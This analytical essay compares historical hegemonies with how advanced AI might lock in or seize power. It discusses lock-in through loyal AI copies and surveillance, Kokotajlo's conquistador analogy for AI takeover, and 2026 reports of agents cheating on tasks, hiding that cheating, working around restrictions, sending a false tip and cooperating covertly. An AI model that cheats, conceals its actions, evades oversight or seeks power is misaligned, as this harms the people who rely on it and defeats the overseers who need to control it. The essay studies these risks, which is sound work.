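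A government could set up slower, more accountable powers in advance. Parliament did not need to prove a case against the East India Company in 1813 or 1833, because the company's charter was about to expire. A licence to train or run the most powerful models could expire too, perhaps every year instead of every twenty, with stricter terms for any developer that had pulled far ahead of the others. The main risk is that a well-connected developer could use the renewals to keep its competitors out, which is the problem Faccio and McConnell describe.

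## Decay inside dominant organisations, and whether AI would prevent it

The East India Company needed a government loan in 1772 partly because its employees in India had grown rich at its expense. Organisations often weaken from within before outsiders take power from them. Employees serve themselves, commitments outgrow income, or a leader dies without an accepted heir. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove all these causes, so a hegemon that used it might last indefinitely.

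### Employees who traded for themselves

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting people who act for you to serve your interests and not their own. The East India Company had an extreme version of it. A letter from London took about half a year to reach India, so the directors could not supervise their agents there. The Company paid its most junior agents as little as £5 a year, but let them trade on their own account within Asia. *The Changing Place of Fraud in Seventeenth-century Public Debates* describes how the agents persuaded the Company to free this private trade.

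Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, finds that private trade and the threat of dismissal kept the Company's contracts with its servants working, while salaries and the bonds that servants posted before joining did little. Servants used the Company's resources for their own business, so dismissal would have cost them far more than their pay. Some did very well. William Monson, whose papers the historian Søren Mentz has studied, held high rank in the Company and was also a leading private merchant in Madras.

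After Plassey, the Company's servants had political power in Bengal as well as goods to sell. They claimed that its exemption from customs duties covered their private trade in salt, tobacco and other local goods, which let them undercut Indian merchants. In 1763 Mir Qasim abolished the duties for everyone, and the dispute grew into the war that ended at Buxar. A parliamentary committee later calculated that Bengal's rulers had given Company servants over £2 million in presents between 1757 and 1765, and servants who had already made their fortunes had little reason to fear dismissal.

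Many Company employees sent their money home by paying cash into its Calcutta treasury in return for bills that the London office had to honour. The Company therefore owed large sums for its own employees' fortunes just as credit dried up in 1772. From the late 1780s Lord Cornwallis raised salaries steeply and barred tax collectors from trading, which reduced the problem but made the administration expensive.

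The Dutch East India Company (VOC) banned most private trade and paid its employees badly, so they smuggled. In 1745 it let senior officials in Batavia (now Jakarta) own shares in a society that sold opium, partly to bring some of the illegal trade into the open. The war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 probably did more to ruin the company than corruption did, although people later joked that VOC stood for the Dutch words for "perished through corruption". Its employees had also smuggled during its most profitable decades.

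### Spain's wars and debts

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy argued that great powers tend to take on more military commitments than their economies can support, which he called imperial overstretch. A country can afford its commitments while it grows faster than its rivals. When growth slows, those commitments take money from the investment that might revive growth.

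Spain under Philip II, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, is one of Kennedy's main examples. By his figures, the crown owed about 100 million ducats when Philip died, and interest took about two-thirds of its revenue. With revenue of roughly 10 million ducats a year, that left a little over 3 million. The war against Dutch rebels cost an average of 2.5 million a year between 1566 and 1654, so in a typical year less than 1 million remained for the navy, the court and every other war. Over those years the crown received 121 million ducats of silver from the Americas, little more than half of what it spent on the Dutch war. Philip stopped payments to his bankers four times, and in 1648 Spain recognised Dutch independence.

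Critics mainly object that Kennedy did not show that military spending causes decline. Britain spent only about 3% of its national income on defence before 1914 and lost its industrial lead anyway. The United States spent about 10% of its output on defence in the 1950s, when it was growing quickly, and about 6% when Kennedy warned that it might be overstretched. Four years after his book came out, the Soviet Union collapsed instead. Its collapse fits his general argument fairly well, since the Soviet military burden was much heavier, but it also shows that the argument is hard to use for prediction. A state can also reduce its commitments in time, as Hadrian did when he gave up Mesopotamia.

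### Alexander's heirs

Alexander of Macedon conquered the Persian Empire in about ten years and died in Babylon in 323 BC, aged 32. His possible heirs were a half-brother whom the generals thought unfit to rule and a son not yet born. The generals made both of them kings and governed in their names. Within about three years, officers murdered the first regent, Perdiccas, and by about 309 BC both kings were dead. The generals and their sons fought one another for some forty years, after which three large kingdoms remained, centred on Egypt, Syria and Macedon.

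Rome later defeated Philip V and Antiochus III, who ruled two of these kingdoms. If the empire had stayed whole, Rome would have faced a much stronger opponent.

An organisation with settled rules for replacing its leader suffers less from a change of leader. John D. Rockefeller stopped running Standard Oil day to day in the 1890s, and the company stayed dominant for years afterwards.

### How AI could make dominance permanent

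*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper assumes that AGI would cost no more than human workers. It says little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

**An institution could preserve its goals exactly.** After Alexander died, his generals could not ask him how to settle their disputes. Written instructions help, but they can't cover every unforeseen event. An institution could store a whole AI mind that understood its founders' wishes, or a digital copy of a founder's brain, and start it up whenever it needed a ruling. It could keep copies in many places so that no local accident destroyed them all. The technology for storing data without errors already exists, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain or built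 an AI system that reliably knows what a person would have wanted in a new situation.

**Developers could make AI systems loyal to those goals.** Such systems could replace the generals, tax collectors and merchants whose private interests caused trouble. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to do this yet. They think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's developers do, because it would need only human-level systems. It could also forbid competing AI, so it could accept slow, expensive checks on its own systems. It would still need training methods that reliably produce a chosen goal, and probably tools for reading an AI system's reasoning from its internal computations.

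**The systems would stay loyal as they learned.** Any useful AI system has to learn about a changing world, and learning might change its goals. The institution could regularly reset its systems to a version it had already tested. Fresh copies could supervise experienced ones, and several copies could vote on important decisions. If each copy had a 1% chance of reaching a disloyal decision, independently of the others, a majority of three would reach one about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. The institution would also need tests that its systems could not tell apart from real situations, because otherwise a disloyal system could behave well only while being tested.

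**The institution could stop everyone else from overthrowing it.** Loyal machines would do all essential work, so a strike or mutiny could not bring it down. In the most extreme version, one AI system would watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting hardware about as powerful as a human brain cost around $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times world output. They cite estimates that computing becomes 6 to 300 times cheaper every decade, so the annual bill ten years later would be between $2 trillion and $117 trillion. They also expect AGI to make the world much richer, and think an institution could probably manage with far less surveillance. This premise requires AI that can run factories, power stations and armies without human help, and many more chips than exist today.

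They do not discuss overextension as a separate cause of decline, though their fourth premise comes closest to answering it. Machines that made conquests cheaper to hold would not stop rulers from starting wars they could not afford, but a hegemon with no serious rivals would have fewer occasions to start one.

Finnveden and colleagues have a more direct answer on succession, since AI systems need not age or die. How much this would change is uncertain. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both can be true, because most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, while the few who die in office may leave successors with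 different ideas.

A larger difficulty for gradual hegemony is that the argument about outside threats assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. An actor still competing with rivals can't forbid their AI, and may lose ground if it keeps its own systems slow and heavily supervised. AI might therefore make dominance much easier to keep than to win. Finnveden and colleagues do allow that an actor that is already dominant could entrench itself gradually, first making itself secure for a few decades, then using that time to make itself secure for centuries.

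Holden Karnofsky, who takes lock-in seriously, also considers the case for it incomplete. In his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument that this century could shape the very long-run future, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### How reliable AI agents are in 2026

The second premise is the easiest to compare with present evidence, because companies already give AI agents work to do on their own. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The rates are averages over 25 scenarios, and those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column shows the chance of at least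 one cheat in ten tasks, if each task independently carried the average risk.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | At least one cheat in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99% |

The best models cheat much less than the worst, so developers can evidently reduce cheating. Even a rate of 0.8% is far too high for an institution that has to trust its agents with every important task for centuries. But a model that takes a shortcut on an office task wouldn't necessarily join a coup, and these tests provide little evidence about whether it would.

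Checking is harder when agents hide what they did. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on computer-security tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. According to The Decoder, it also warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

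Agents also break rules outside tests designed to catch them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted in ways it should not have on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Sometimes it worked around a restriction to do so. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one July case, Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia while making up and performing example tasks on random web pages.

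These failures differ from those of the East India Company's servants, who deliberately enriched themselves. In a separate assessment of more serious security incidents, Anthropic found that its models pursued nothing beyond their assigned exercises, and that the trouble came from how they carried them out. The models did not conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. Less reassuringly, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that OpenAI's internal agents were communicating and collaborating before a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

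Cooperation of this kind matters for the voting scheme, which works only if copies go wrong independently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had programming problems they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. One OpenAI model broke it 7% of the time when working alone. When agents running the same model saw that a check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of them cheated. If five voting copies had all seen such a cheat, and each then had a 94% chance of going wrong, the majority would be wrong more than 99% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

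Supervision had only a limited effect on cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, they held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

Other results favour the scheme that Finnveden and colleagues propose. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so resetting agents seems to limit how far bad habits spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, although it did in Gray Swan's tests. All the problems involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the numbers may not apply to other work.

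### Disobedient agents can still gain power

Unreliable AI agents are a serious problem for a company or government that wants to use them to dominate others. It may not know what the agents are doing, and it has to keep people to check them. Those people can still refuse orders or leave.

An organisation's leaders can lose control of their agents while the agents grow more powerful. The East India Company's directors often opposed expensive wars in India, but their employees there waged the wars anyway. This disobedience weakened London's control over the Company but did little to protect the Indian states. AI systems that pursued their own goals could likewise escape their developer's control and take power for themselves. Finnveden and colleagues think that if developers keep building more capable systems without learning to control them, the likely result is rule by misaligned AI (AI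 whose goals differ from those people intended) rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

Such an AI system would have its own principal-agent problem, because it would have to keep its copies and successors loyal to its goals. The copies might disagree if each cared mainly about its own survival. Exact copying would give it a better start than any human ruler has had, but Vaid's results show that identical models can behave very differently after seeing different things. The incidents of 2026 were far less serious than a bid for power, but they are evidence that developers' control is imperfect. This makes permanent rule by a human group harder to achieve for now, and rule by AI systems somewhat easier to imagine.

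### When everyone obeys

Even if developers solved the problem of loyalty, an organisation in which everyone obeyed might fail to notice its own mistakes, and it would lose the disloyal subordinates who can be useful when the leader is wrong. The Han historian Sima Qian writes that in the last years of Qin, the Second Emperor punished an official for reporting that rebellion had broken out in the east. Later messengers told him that local officials were dealing with a few bandits. Like other Han stories about Qin, this one may be unfair, but the danger is familiar from many other strict hierarchies.

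Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this by describing AI systems that would be loyal to the institution's goals and at least as competent and creative as a capable, highly motivated person. Such a system would have reported the rebellion, because hiding it would have harmed the state. The institution could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders and have them debate it. It could make most of its rules permanent but keep some deliberate ways to change course, such as voting or moral reflection.

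Present models fall short of this. Vaid notes that developers train them to produce work that human evaluators prefer, and that they therefore tend to agree with users. A system that learned to please its ruler would repeat the messengers' mistake even if it had no private interests.

The reply also works much better for mistakes about facts than for mistakes in the goals themselves. An institution determined to protect its goals would treat a good argument against them as a source of disloyalty. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution could keep even incoherent values stable by preventing philosophical progress, and could halt technological progress too if it feared change enough. An institution that did this would probably fall behind and lose its position if it had rivals nearby, but without them it could go on making the same mistake for a very long time.

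## What the historical record can and cannot predict

Nobody has yet had the loyal machines that Finnveden and colleagues describe. Of the seven historical cases compared at the start, only Google still dominates its field. Researchers have measured how long large companies, leading brands and empires usually last, and we can use these figures to roughly estimate the chance that a leader would lose its place during a slow takeoff. But the estimate depends heavily on how we apply the figures to AI, and choosing different past cases can change it a hundredfold.

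### A generation that outlasted its members

*Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest American manufacturing and mining companies of 1955 with those of 2018, using lists from Fortune magazine. Only 21% of the 1955 companies were still on the list in 2018. Another 21% survived inside a company that had bought them, as Quaker Oats did inside PepsiCo, and 22% went to foreign buyers, which the American list leaves out. Some of these purchases were rescues, as when US Steel bought National Steel out of bankruptcy.

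Yet on the lists for 1917, 1955 and 2018 alike, the founding years of the largest industrial companies cluster between 1880 and 1920, so their median age rose from 30 to 57 and then to 98. Of the 388 industrial companies on the 2018 list, 137 were founded in those four decades, but only 50 of the 137 had been among the top 388 in 1955. The other 87, including Harley-Davidson, Nucor and Xerox, joined the top group later.

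Ma and colleagues explain this with a model of how companies enter a market, grow and die. In the late nineteenth century it became much cheaper to build factories that relied on heavy machinery and grew more efficient with size. New companies could adopt these methods from the start, while older ones were organised around smaller-scale production and found it hard to change. The new companies then improved with experience, which gave them an advantage over later entrants. Each company still had its own good and bad luck, so the leaders within the generation kept changing. With ordinary amounts of luck, the model reproduces both the generation's persistence and the turnover within it.

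Two other explanations fit less well. American manufacturing grew quickly until about 1970, but in the model that growth favours companies founded in the 1960s. Rising costs of entry would protect the companies of 1900 from later competitors, but would not distinguish them from those founded earlier in the nineteenth century.

Nine of the 50 largest retailers and wholesalers of the mid-1950s were still in the top 50 in 2018. That share, 18%, is close to the industrial figure, but retail had no lasting generation of leaders. Younger companies replaced most of those that dropped out, so the typical age of the top 50 hardly changed. Ma and colleagues find no sign that retailers improve with experience, and suggest that a good shop may be easier to copy than a good factory.

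AI developers could follow either pattern. If today's leading developers learn things that later entrants can't copy, they may stay ahead as a group for decades while their order within the group keeps changing. A forecaster could then be fairly confident that one of them would lead in 2050 but have little idea which one.

### From survival to a yearly risk

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a leader loses its position. If it stays constant at h, the share of leaders still in position after t years is e^(−ht). Of the industrial companies, 21% kept their position for 63 years, so h is about 2.5% a year, and half would lose their position within 28 years. Over a four-year takeoff, a leader with this hazard rate has a 9% chance of losing its position. If the hazard rate were ten times as high, the chance would be 63%.

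Being among the 388 largest companies is far from dominance. *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (Golder, Irwin and Mitra, 2013) covers something closer to it, tracking the top brand in each of 125 product categories from 1921 to 2010. The time it took for half of the leading brands to lose their lead ranged from 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product. Food brands kept their lead longer than clothing brands. According to the Tuck School of Business's *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb*, 95% of leading brands keep their lead from one year to the next, but the 5% that lose it each year add up to a large share over decades.

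Brands that lost the lead rarely got it back. *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership*, published in strategy+business, reports that a former leader returned in only 4% of the intervals between the dates studied. Short dips were more often reversed. In quarterly data for 2003 to 2008, 1,004 brands regained first place within three quarters, but only 219 did so in the next 13. A few months in second place, which Anthropic and OpenAI have each had, is therefore weak evidence that a leader has permanently lost its position.

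Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, followed more than 25,000 listed North American companies and found that about half disappeared within a decade, whatever their age or industry. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%.

Empires lasted much longer. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman studied 41 ancient empires and estimated that they lasted about 220 years on average. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, studied 168 empires from the past five thousand years and got an average of 298 years.

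The table converts each of these figures into a hazard rate, assuming that the rate is constant.

| Group and what counts as loss | Hazard per year | Half-life | Chance of loss in four years | The same with ten times the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top industrial companies, leaving the list | 2.5% | 28 years | 9% | 63% |
| The same companies, counting those inside a listed buyer as survivors | 1.4% | 50 years | 5% | 42% |
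| Leading brands, losing first place | 5.1% | 14 years | 19% | 87% |
| Listed companies, disappearing | 6.9% | 10 years | 24% | 94% |
| Empires, Arbesman's average | 0.45% | 152 years | 2% | 17% |
| Empires, Ciliberti's average | 0.34% | 207 years | 1% | 13% |

A constant hazard rate means that an empire that has lasted four centuries is as likely to fall next year as a new one. Ciliberti finds that the lifespans fit this pattern well, though he notes that a good fit does not prove it. By contrast, Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes a study of 324 premodern states, which found that their risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off. If that study is right, a new hegemon would be safer in its first few years than the averages in the table imply.

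The company figures also fit poorly with the assumption of a constant hazard rate. In Faccio and McConnell's study of large firms, 43.8% kept their place over 18 years, which implies a hazard rate of 4.6% a year. At that rate, fewer than 1% would last 108 years, but 13.6% did. Turnover may have sped up, or fragile firms may drop out early and leave sturdier ones behind. If the second explanation is right, an average hazard rate is a poor guide to how long any particular leader will last.

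An empire's size also gives little warning of its collapse. Ciliberti measured size by the number of modern countries an empire covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to about one and a half times their starting size and stayed there until they collapsed. Longer-lived empires shrank over roughly the last fifth of their existence, but were usually still large at the end.

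### Which clock the hazard follows

The difference between 9% and 63% comes entirely from how the hazard rate changes when technology advances faster. Some causes of decline don't speed up with technology. The case against Standard Oil took four and a half years, and better AI would not by itself have made the judges hold hearings sooner. Elections, the expiry of contracts and the ageing of founders also run on fixed timescales. Other causes depend on how quickly people invent things. Windows lost its dominance of computing because Apple and Google built phones, and a tenfold increase in the pace of invention might have brought that about in a tenth of the time.

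Most leaders face both kinds of threat. The table below is based on the industrial companies' 2.5%, assuming that part of it rises tenfold and the rest stays the same.

| Share of the hazard that speeds up | Chance of loss in four years | Chance of loss in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 22% |
| A quarter | 28% | 55% |
| Half | 42% | 74% |
| All | 63% | 92% |

Speeding up even a modest share of the hazard makes a large difference. A tenfold speedup is only the bottom of the range Christiano proposed for advanced AI. If all of the hazard sped up a hundredfold, the leader would almost certainly lose its position within four years.

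There is some evidence that a leader's risk of being displaced varies with technology. In Tuck School of Business' *A Few Words On…Brand Leadership*, Golder says that a brand can expect to lead for 11 to 16 years in a mature market and for less time in a technology market. Leadership in his data also became less secure over the twentieth century.

However, the relationship seems to have reversed after 2000. *Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) calculates how often one of the four largest firms in an American industry drops out of the top four within four years. According to Boston University's summary of the research, that risk had been rising since 1970 and then fell sharply, although computers kept improving. EnterpriseAM quotes Bessen as saying that it fell from over 20% to around 10%.

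Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the fall to software that leading firms write for their own use, such as the systems Walmart and Amazon use to manage stock and deliveries. The leaders' spending on such software grew much faster than their competitors'. The gaps between leaders and competitors in mergers, research spending and lobbying did not widen at the same time, which makes those explanations less likely. Leaders that charged high prices relative to their costs lost their places more often, as one would expect if high prices attract competitors.

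Faster technology therefore endangers a leader mainly when outsiders control it. If the leader gets the best new tools first, its risk of losing its lead in any given year may fall as technology speeds up. An AI developer would have this advantage if it kept its best model for its own research, but selling the model to everybody would help its competitors improve.

None of these figures measures the chance that nobody dominates. When one leading brand falls, another takes first place, often by a wide margin. Today's leading AI developer could have a 63% chance of losing its position even if some developer is nearly certain to end up dominant.

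### How the cases were chosen

Selection affects even large datasets. Golder and colleagues dropped product types that had almost vanished, such as typewriters and fountain pens, so their figures leave out leaders that fell along with their markets. Daepp and colleagues found a half-life of about seven years when they counted only companies that both appeared and disappeared during the study period, which excluded every company still in business at the end. Including the survivors cut the estimated hazard rate from about 10% a year to about 6%.

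Historical examples have a stronger bias because people choose them for their success. Golder found that the first company in a new market usually fails early, and that people later remember a more successful one as the pioneer. Even choosing dates at random favours lasting leaders. Suppose a market has one leader that lasts 50 years and five that last 10 years each. Someone who picks a year at random has an even chance of picking the long-lived leader, although it is only one of six leaders.

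The seven cases in this history have the same problem, and so do the 42 once-dominant manufacturers that Caves and colleagues studied. The seven are also not independent. Qin borrowed its reforms from Wei, and the English East India Company learned from the French how to drill Indian infantry. The American government sued Standard Oil, Bell and Google under the same law, and each case shaped how judges approached the next. These three cases therefore provide less evidence about how states respond to monopolies than three cases from unrelated legal systems would.

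No past hegemon ruled the whole world or could copy its workers. An AI hegemon that did both would probably be less likely to collapse in a given year than the hazard rates for empires suggest. Ciliberti thinks large empires are most likely to collapse because of rare outside shocks, such as an invasion or a severe change in climate. A world hegemon would have nobody left to invade it, and loyal copies would spare it many of the disputes that weakened earlier hegemons.

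Measured lifespans also depend on how one defines an actor. In Ciliberti's data, each Chinese dynasty is a separate empire, but Rome and Byzantium count as one. By this definition, Qin ended after a few years of rule over China. Measured by the system of government it built, much of which the Han dynasty kept, Qin lasted far longer. China's dynasties, like the industrial companies of 1900, were replaced while the larger system they belonged to continued.

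### Estimating something that has never happened

Baker points out that nobody has ever taken over the world, but that doesn't prove nobody will. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened in none of n similar cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). His rule assumes that the cases are alike and that nobody knew anything about the odds beforehand.

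The table applies it to world hegemony. Every class contains no successes, so the only thing that changes is the number of cases.

| Reference class | Past cases | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Largest American industrial companies of 1955 | 388 | 0.3% |
| Empires in Ciliberti's data | 168 | 0.6% |
| Decades since 1500, when ships were beginning to link the continents | 52 | 2% |
| Decades since 1945, when bombers and nuclear weapons gave states a much longer reach | 8 | 10% |
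| Earlier industrial revolutions (steam, electricity, computing) | 3 | 20% |
| Earlier transitions to AI that can do all human work | 0 | 50% |

The last figure reflects ignorance rather than danger, because with no past cases the rule treats yes and no as equally likely. The higher rows are not much more informative. An Assyrian king could not have ruled the Americas however well he governed, so his failure to do so is no evidence about an actor who could reach them. Most companies on the 1955 list were trying to sell products, not to dominate the world. Adding hundreds of cases in which success was impossible, or in which nobody tried, lowers the estimate without adding relevant evidence.

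The administrative limits on past empires may not hold for AI either. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a participant discussing a talk by Kokotajlo estimates that large premodern empires seldom ruled more than about 60 million people, and that the Mongols reached around 110 million and split within a generation. But Qing China ruled about 300 million people by 1800 and lasted until 1912, so better administration can raise the limit, and AI might raise it further.

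### Three conquests with small forces

Much faster takeovers pose the strongest challenge to cases such as Rome and Standard Oil. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three commanders from Spain and Portugal who defeated or displaced far larger powers in the early sixteenth century. It argues that an actor doesn't need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over.

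Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and over 200,000 lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest and took the emperor hostage. When the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan then drove him out with heavy losses, but he found refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and raised a wider revolt. At the final siege in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies.

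Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was larger than the Aztecs' but just coming out of a civil war. Pizarro invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and captured him. He then ruled through Atahualpa and, after killing him, through other emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the old capital. The Spanish did not control the whole region until 1572.

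Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control the trade of the Indian Ocean for Portugal by seizing the region's main ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo dates the plan from 1506 and is too generous in considering it complete by 1513, because Afonso failed to take Aden that year and Portugal never fully closed the route through the Red Sea. Still, within a few years a small and distant kingdom had become the leading naval power in the Indian Ocean.

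Better technology mattered in all three conquests, but Kokotajlo doubts it was enough. He asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the Europeans' other advantage was experience. The Portuguese had spent over a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never met such opponents and misjudged what they would do.

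In his talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as largely diplomatic. A newcomer persuades people to obey by looking more likely to win than the other candidates, and each victory brings allies for the next fight. Rome grew in much the same way, and so did the English East India Company after Plassey. The conquistadors therefore followed the same process faster, which makes their conquests harder to dismiss as a different kind of event.

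A participant in the discussion compares conquest to an epidemic. If the comparison holds, the extent of a conquest is hard to forecast. When each region an invader takes gives it enough strength to take 0.9 more, on average, the conquests die out after about ten regions. When each region gives it enough strength to take 1.1 more, the conquests can continue until no regions are left. A small difference in advantage, which nobody could measure beforehand, can therefore determine whether a power stays local or spreads across a continent.

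### Luck, allies and disease

Kokotajlo rejects the charge of picking examples to suit his argument. He points out that all three conquerors came from the same small part of the world within one generation, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He also says that he started with only Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that a similar case existed, and found Afonso by searching. The prediction supports his case, but someone who searches for successful conquerors will usually find one. A fair test would have been to choose expeditions of a certain size and then check how they ended.

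Many expeditions to the Americas ended badly. Asked about failures at the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around, found little and died. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés defeated, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them are known to have survived. Both expeditions that reached a large American empire succeeded, so if only those count, Laplace's rule, (s + 1)/(n + 2) for s successes in n attempts, gives the next one a 75% chance. Adding a dozen failed expeditions lowers this to 19%. Kokotajlo could reasonably reply that expeditions that found no empire shouldn't count as failed conquests.

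Local allies are a more serious complication. Participants in the same discussion point out that many of the peoples of Mexico were enemies of one another and looked for partners against the strongest local power. Tlaxcala was balancing against the Aztecs, much as Rhodes and Pergamon had balanced against Macedon, and in both cases the ally they chose became the hegemon. The Spanish at first left local rulers and tribute systems in place, and took much longer to establish direct control. This weakens the picture of 500 men defeating millions, but it supports Kokotajlo's broader claim that a small actor can win by taking sides in other people's conflicts.

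The main objection is that disease decided these wars. The peoples of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox and other European illnesses, which killed a large part of the population. Readers who raised this point persuaded Kokotajlo to limit his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew that caveat after reading three history books.

He replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even if disease cut the strength of the American empires by 90%, a victory over a state 10,000 times the size of the invading force would still amount to a victory over one 1,000 times its size. A critic answered that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command breaks down and nobody can organise a defence.

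Disease played a different role in each of the three cases. Cortés seized the emperor in 1519, before smallpox reached central Mexico, so disease can't explain how he got into the capital. Smallpox did strike before the final siege and killed the next emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor and so caused the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Afonso had no help from disease, but he took ports and left the great land empires alone. The English East India Company fought the Mughals in the 1680s, before their empire fell apart, and lost. Kokotajlo was probably wrong to drop his caveat completely. An intact land empire without an epidemic was usually too strong for a small European force, though Mexico shows that deep resentment among an empire's subjects can be nearly as useful to an invader as disorder.

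Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system might take power with technology only somewhat better than everyone else's, even in a slow takeoff in which people control most other systems. It might do so through human followers who benefit from its advice. But a slow takeoff would remove part of the advantage the conquistadors had. Atahualpa had no earlier ambushes to learn from, while governments would have years of experience with weaker AI systems, including their deceptions. Japan had seen what Western navies did to China, and starting in the 1850s it rebuilt its army and industry and stayed independent. However, experience with weak systems may not prepare people for strong ones, and AI systems could study past conquests as easily as their opponents could.

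### What critics of analogy recommend

Some historians object to comparing empires at all. Ciliberti summarises a 2006 warning by the historian Susan Reynolds that using a single label for states as different as Rome, the Mongols and Britain invites false analogies. Many empires ruled through allies and client states and had far less control over their outer regions than the word "empire" suggests. Reynolds recommended studying particular institutions, relationships and power structures. Ciliberti counts empires anyway, arguing that a simple definition is good enough for measuring how long they last and how far they extend.

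For AI, her advice would mean asking who can dismiss a developer's managers, who can switch off its data centres, and which customers could leave within a month. The answers can differ greatly between two companies with the same market share. They can also change within a year, and a forecaster can't detect that change from a hazard rate taken from the past century.

One contributor to the online discussion *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* would instead rely on social scientists' general models of war. The contributor says these models are based on decades of observation, work even when the two sides differ greatly in power and aims, and rarely predict war as the normal outcome.

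Two sides in a dispute can often do better by settling than by fighting, because fighting destroys things they both want. Suppose two actors dispute something worth 100, the stronger has an 80% chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger side can expect 70 from a war and the weaker side 10, so any agreement that gives the stronger side between 70 and 90 is better for both. A powerful AI system might therefore prefer to settle even when it could win, contrary to stories in which it attacks as soon as it can.

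But such models are less reassuring about gradual dominance than about war. They also depend on both sides keeping their agreements, and the Spanish broke their treaties with the allies who had helped them take Mexico. If the stronger side's chance of winning later rises to 95%, it can demand a new agreement. The weaker side could then expect a loss of 5 from fighting, so it would do better to hand over everything peacefully.
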